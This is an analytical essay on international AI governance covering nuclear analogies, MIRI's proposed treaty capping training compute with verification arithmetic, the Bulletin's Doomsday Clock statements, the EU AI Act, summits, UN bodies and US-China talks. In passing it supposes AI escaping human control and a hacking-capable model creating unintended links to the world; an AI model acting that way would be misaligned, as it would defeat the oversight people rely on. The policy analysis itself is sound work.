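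Horowitz and Kahn also pointed to a difference that Klyman and Piliero had not developed. Even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so it makes sense to ask whether a country has one. AI's value, like that of engines or electricity, depends on how good it is and rises gradually, so an inspector would have no obvious threshold to check for. This argument is strong for AI in general but weaker for particular abilities. Anthropic treated the hacking skill of Mythos Preview as a reason to restrict access, which is a kind of threshold, though one set by a company. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

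Klyman and Piliero would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. This approach suits AI in medicine or banking, where regulators already have authority over the people using it. It is less clear what such a body could do about a developer that ignores it, because a country cannot block a file as easily as it can refuse to let an unsafe airliner land.

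Hatz partly defends the nuclear comparison in her review of research that draws lessons from it for AI. She names Klyman and Piliero among the critics who think the two technologies are too different, and replies that the comparison has uses even if they are. It gives people terms for strategic problems such as deterrence. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because serious people in 1946 considered giving an international body control of atomic energy.

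Its other use is to warn people about what fails. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work is included in the review, notes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its extreme secrecy. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because secrecy would not keep their rivals far enough behind to leave time for it.

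This is a useful correction, but Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so nearly all their authors presumably already thought the comparison was worthwhile. Her review shows that the comparison helps researchers think, but not that a nuclear-style agreement would work.

### A treaty to cap training

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, made the most ambitious use of nuclear precedents. Its researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, possibly for decades. They see the main danger as the creation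 of such a system, whatever its owner intends, so they think limits on conduct would come too late.

The treaty would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban starts at a hundredth of the threshold that Belfield described, and training DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times the permitted amount. People could continue to use existing models.

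To enforce the cap, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. Some arithmetic shows why such a small number might be enough. If each chip does 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second and developers get 40 per cent of that speed, then

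16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> calculations a day

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (5.5 × 10<sup>20</sup>) ≈ 1,800 days

A hidden cluster of this size would need about five years to reach the banned level, or perhaps half that with less precise arithmetic.

However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> calculations today would take 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81, times fewer. The same 16 chips could do those 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> or so calculations in about three weeks. A cap on computation would therefore fail within a few years if research continued, so the treaty also restricts research that makes training more efficient or advances towards superintelligence.

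The research ban looks like the hardest part to verify. The authors think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. But ideas leave even less evidence than germs, and the Soviet biological programme stayed largely hidden for years despite having a far larger physical presence.

The authors acknowledge other weaknesses, including that the political will does not exist. Their monitoring is meant to catch secret cheating and could not stop a country that openly defied the treaty. Such a country might move quickly because the chips would still exist. The United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose secrets. The authors also warn that controls on training will no longer be enough if anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or that could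 automate much of AI research. Delay makes that more likely, and because open-weight models are about three months behind, one company might not be the only one with such a model for long.

If sanctions failed, the treaty would permit narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence, according to MIRI's *Summary*. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on a similar threat without requiring a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance has less reason to make one. But the rivals must notice the bid in time, and if they don't agree on what counts as one, they may attack a harmless project. Force can also damage monitoring, as it did in Iran.

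In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said the precedents show that governments have done somewhat similar things before, but acknowledged flaws in earlier agreements. Some of those agreements have since collapsed or expired, including the 1987 missile treaty, which the draft treaty uses as a model for monitoring chip factories. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that the treaty-based approach can work again now that China is becoming a third nuclear peer, but suggests there is more room for agreement on AI's role in nuclear weapons.

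Public pressure could change what governments will consider. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026), published in the Bulletin, describes an assembly at the Vatican where Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders urged governments to halt both the AI and nuclear arms races. The assembly made this appeal, not the Bulletin's Science and Security Board.

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the full treaty at once. In its suggested first stage, the United States and China would promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels and tell each other about major training runs in advance. These steps closely resemble what Klyman and Piliero proposed in 2024, so governments could begin with them before deciding whether a cap on training should follow.

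## How the Bulletin judged AI laws, summits and UN talks, 2024 to 2026

The Bulletin's Science and Security Board, which sets the Doomsday Clock, commented each January on what governments had done about AI, while outside authors argued in the magazine about treaties and inspectors. In the AI passages of its 2024, 2025 and 2026 Clock statements, the board asked for agreed rules on particular uses of AI and took no position on an IAEA for AI. This puts it closer to Klyman and Piliero than to OpenAI. The board set the Clock at 90 seconds to midnight in 2024, 89 in 2025 and 85 in 2026, with AI as one reason among many.

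### Four measures and what became of them

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the Board welcomed the first steps many countries had taken to regulate AI. It named four: the European Union's proposed rules, an executive order by President Biden, the Bletchley Declaration and a declaration on military AI.

The EU's proposal became law in 2024 as the AI Act. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as recruitment and policing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models that August. In November 2025 the European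 Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Two months later, the Board wrote in the Bulletin's 2026 statement that the American government and industry lobbyists were pressing the EU to delay or weaken the Act.

Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Eight days later the Board published *Closer than ever* (2025), which still listed the order among the promising first steps. It also refers to "the outgoing Biden administration", so the Board had probably finished most of the text before the inauguration.

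In January 2026 the Bulletin's Board belatedly condemned the revocation of the order as "a dangerous prioritization of innovation over safety". The criticism seems fair, though the order had been modest. It required companies to report their test results but not to get permission before releasing a model.

American policy has since moved partway back. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order has the basic structure of a workable system but complains that it is voluntary. By October the administration also had an unpublished framework, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls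 de facto licensing. He points out that outsiders don't know exactly which models it covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for any international agency, because its examiners could not test a model that an American company was forbidden to show them.

The other two measures on the 2024 list were not binding. In the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI Safety Summit, 28 countries agreed to study the risks of advanced AI together. Under the military declaration, an American initiative that 51 states had endorsed by January 2024, armed forces should test AI systems thoroughly, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. China and Russia did not endorse it. An early version also committed states to keeping humans in control of decisions about using nuclear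 weapons, but the United States removed this from the final text.

The Board dropped both declarations from its list in 2025 without saying why. The two remaining measures hardly cover the uses of AI that the Board worries about most. The AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and Biden's order left most military AI to a separate memorandum.

### Whether AI is an existential threat

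The Board's view of whether AI threatens humanity's existence has changed, but not steadily in one direction. In 2024 it called the question "highly contested", noting that some respected experts feared AI might pose such a threat, while others found the idea speculative and a distraction from present harms. In 2025 the Board itself called the potential for large language models to be an existential threat on their own "highly speculative". It had become, if anything, more sceptical about the models then available, although it added that the dangers would grow with each new generation.

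In 2026 the Board dropped the word "speculative" and listed "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" with nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology, followed by "other apocalyptic dangers". This looks like a real change of emphasis, but the accompanying detailed section on AI still discusses factual errors, disinformation and weapons, and does not mention an AI escaping human control. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who thinks that is the most urgent danger, pressed the Board's chair, the physicist Daniel Holz, on the omission (Shapira, 2026).

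The Board defended its earlier scepticism in 2024 by arguing that AI can do physical harm only through a link to a device that acts on the world. Connecting ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button would endanger humanity, "but the existential threat would be from nuclear weapons, not AI". If that is right, governments should concentrate on what people connect AI to. This helps explain why the Board wants rules for uses of AI and has not asked for limits on training.

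The argument is sound but limited, and it is less reassuring than it seems. People are already making such links. The Board itself gave the example of researchers who had connected language models to a robotic laboratory, which then made new materials. A model with the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview might also create a link that nobody intended. In 2025 the Board widened its condition to include a link to "decisions that humans make about that world". Almost any influential AI system meets this wider condition, so it no longer excludes much.

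Some contributors to the magazine were less hesitant than the Board. In the December 2025 issue, "Stopping the Clock on catastrophic AI risk" argued that AI was already powerful enough to create new global risks and worsen old ones. Another essay warned that leaders' current choices about AI could shape events for generations, and called for researchers from many fields to work together on those choices.

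Two more essays in the issue dealt with AI's effect on what people believe, a danger on which the Board has been consistent. One argued that the abundance of data in a modern nuclear crisis also brings more noise and deception, so leaders may misread what a rival is doing. The other was about people who choose information they already agree with, at a time when anyone can fake a convincing video. In 2024 and 2025 the Board wrote that AI's corruption of information "may be" an important factor in preventing the world from dealing with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By 2026 it wrote that this would "likely remain an important obstacle". AI can corrupt information without being especially capable or having goals of its own, which may be why the Board has been more willing to assert this danger.

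### Rules for weapons, nuclear command and biology

In 2024 and 2025 the Board said, in almost the same words, that regulating AI posed two challenges. Countries would first have to agree on which areas needed common rules, such as the military and biotechnology, and then on what the rules should be and how to carry them out. In 2026 the Board was more specific about who should act, asking the United States, Russia and China to discuss "meaningful guidelines" for military AI, particularly in nuclear command and control. Command and control systems detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to the forces.

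According to the Bulletin's 2025 statement, there were several reports of AI in targeting systems in Ukraine, Israel had reportedly used AI to draw up lists of targets in Gaza, and Russia planned to put AI into its nuclear command system. The head of US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces, had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might become part of the systems that support that decision.

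The Board replied in 2026 that relying too heavily on opaque systems would be dangerous even with a human in charge. This is a good point, because a president with ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, and only an AI's summary of the radar data to go on, would still make the decision but could do little to check the summary.

It also shows how little the best-known promise in this area covers. In November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their promise left out the software that shapes that decision. The Board did not mention the promise in its discussion of AI two months later, although it came from two of the three governments the Board most wanted to see talking.

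The UN General Assembly went a little further on 1 December 2025, when it adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution that called for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI. In committee a month earlier, 115 countries voted for it, 8 voted against and 44 abstained, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A more general resolution on military AI passed by 166 votes to 5.

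CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026) quotes the Bulletin as calling the nuclear resolution "a major steppingstone" because it moved the debate beyond the basic idea of keeping humans in control. The quotation seems to come from an article advertised in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) newsletter, not from the Board. The resolution may have moved the debate, but General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against this one, as RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) points out. The countries that voted for it therefore have no nuclear command systems of their own to change.

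Biology is different because a single government can do a good deal by itself, such as requiring companies that make DNA to order to check what customers request. The Board wrote in 2025 that advances in AI had raised the risk of terrorists or countries designing biological weapons for which no countermeasures exist. It added that governments and scientists were reluctant to restrict AI in biology for fear of missing breakthroughs. In 2026 it called for national regulation and international agreements to make such weapons less likely. That September the magazine published Guerra (2026), *Newly created viruses are a warning*, an opinion article prompted by scientists who had used AI to produce novel viruses. Guerra wants several layers of defence in place before anyone demonstrates that AI can help make a weapon.

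### The summits in Paris and Delhi

The Bletchley meeting had started a series of summits. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the third, in Paris. These frameworks would set out how the companies would handle severe risks.

On 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened, the Bulletin published an article by Mia Hoffmann, Mina Narayanan and Owen Daniels of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. France hoped to establish a shared and effective framework for governing AI. The researchers asked in their title whether the summit would produce a unified approach "or just be another conference" (CSET's page for *Will the Paris artificial intelligence summit set a unified approach*, 2025).

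The Paris summit did not produce a unified approach. In *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, Olson reports that about 60 of the more than 100 countries present signed the final statement, and finds almost nothing about safety in its 799 words. Simon Fraser University's *The Paris AI Summit* (2025) notes that China and India signed but the United States and Britain refused. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes "deep fractures" between governments.

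According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the organisers changed the programme to leave out any follow-up on the promises companies had made in Seoul. This probably mattered more than the missing signatures. The promises were voluntary, but they had a deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had published its document. Reviewing them in public would have been a small start on verification and would not have needed a treaty.

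A year later, in February 2026, the United States and Britain joined China in endorsing the declaration of the next summit, in Delhi. The declaration's commitments were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, so the American endorsement was little evidence that Washington now supported it.

After the trouble in Paris, RUSI proposed a narrower approach focused on security risks, with other countries mediating between the major powers. The Board had been asking for something similar since 2024. Governments at a general AI summit can find plenty of harmless subjects to agree on without addressing the hard one, which a meeting about nuclear warning systems would have to address.

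### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN has set up permanent bodies, which the summits lack. After Guterres formed an advisory group in 2023, all 193 member states adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, promising closer cooperation on AI. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker 2026) describes how the General Assembly then created, in August 2025, a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue for governments to discuss it. The panel resembles the climate-style body that Afina and Lewis preferred to an IAEA-style agency in 2023, and neither it nor the Dialogue has the power to carry out inspections.

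At the Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, governments, companies, academics and campaigners met for two days to discuss how to regulate AI, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), New York University's Center on International Cooperation had urged the Dialogue to avoid another declaration of principles. The Center wanted a single framework with annexes that governments could negotiate one by one, including a common way to evaluate the most advanced models. A common evaluation method would help even countries that never accept inspectors, because governments now have little basis for comparing different developers' test results.

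For now the arrangements look more like what the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted, a collection of overlapping institutions with no central agency. One advantage is that a single country's refusal does not stop all the others, but a government can also easily favor whichever body has the weakest requirements.

Some pressure for more controls now comes from the industry. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the heads of major AI companies pleaded with the UN in September 2026 to set controls on the technology they were building. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

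On 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He is stepping down after ten years, as Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) discuss in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, and his term ends on 31 December. His successor will inherit the deadline, along with the American position that Kratsios stated in Delhi. The IAEA opened almost four years after Eisenhower's speech, even with both superpowers eventually in support, so a year seems very short for setting up anything with real oversight powers.

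### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The Board has not yet judged the talks that come closest to its requests, because its next Clock statement is due in January 2027. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials defended the talks on grounds of self-interest, because Washington could learn about Chinese advances and weaknesses. China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States. That need not spoil the talks, but both sides will be careful about what they reveal.

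When Xi visited Washington in September, the United States announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders signed no formal agreement on AI. On 12 November the two governments were still developing the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The channel would cover serious incidents involving either country's models, and the governments also plan to share good practice in testing models.

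An AI incident channel is harder for governments to use than the 1972 naval agreement, because a government may have to admit to a failure that its rival has not noticed. In a near-collision at sea, both crews had usually seen what happened. The channel will probably work best for incidents that the rival can already detect, such as an AI agent breaking into the rival's computers.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). The understanding Bessent described is much broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which the White House put in writing and which covered only the use of nuclear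 weapons.

It also falls short of the guidelines that the Board requested. Russia took no part, although it has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and, by the Board's account, plans to use AI in commanding it. The word "involved" is also vague. It could describe an officer who spends an hour checking one target proposed by an AI, or one who approves a list of a hundred in a few minutes. Unless the two governments write down which they mean, neither can accuse the other of breaking the agreement.
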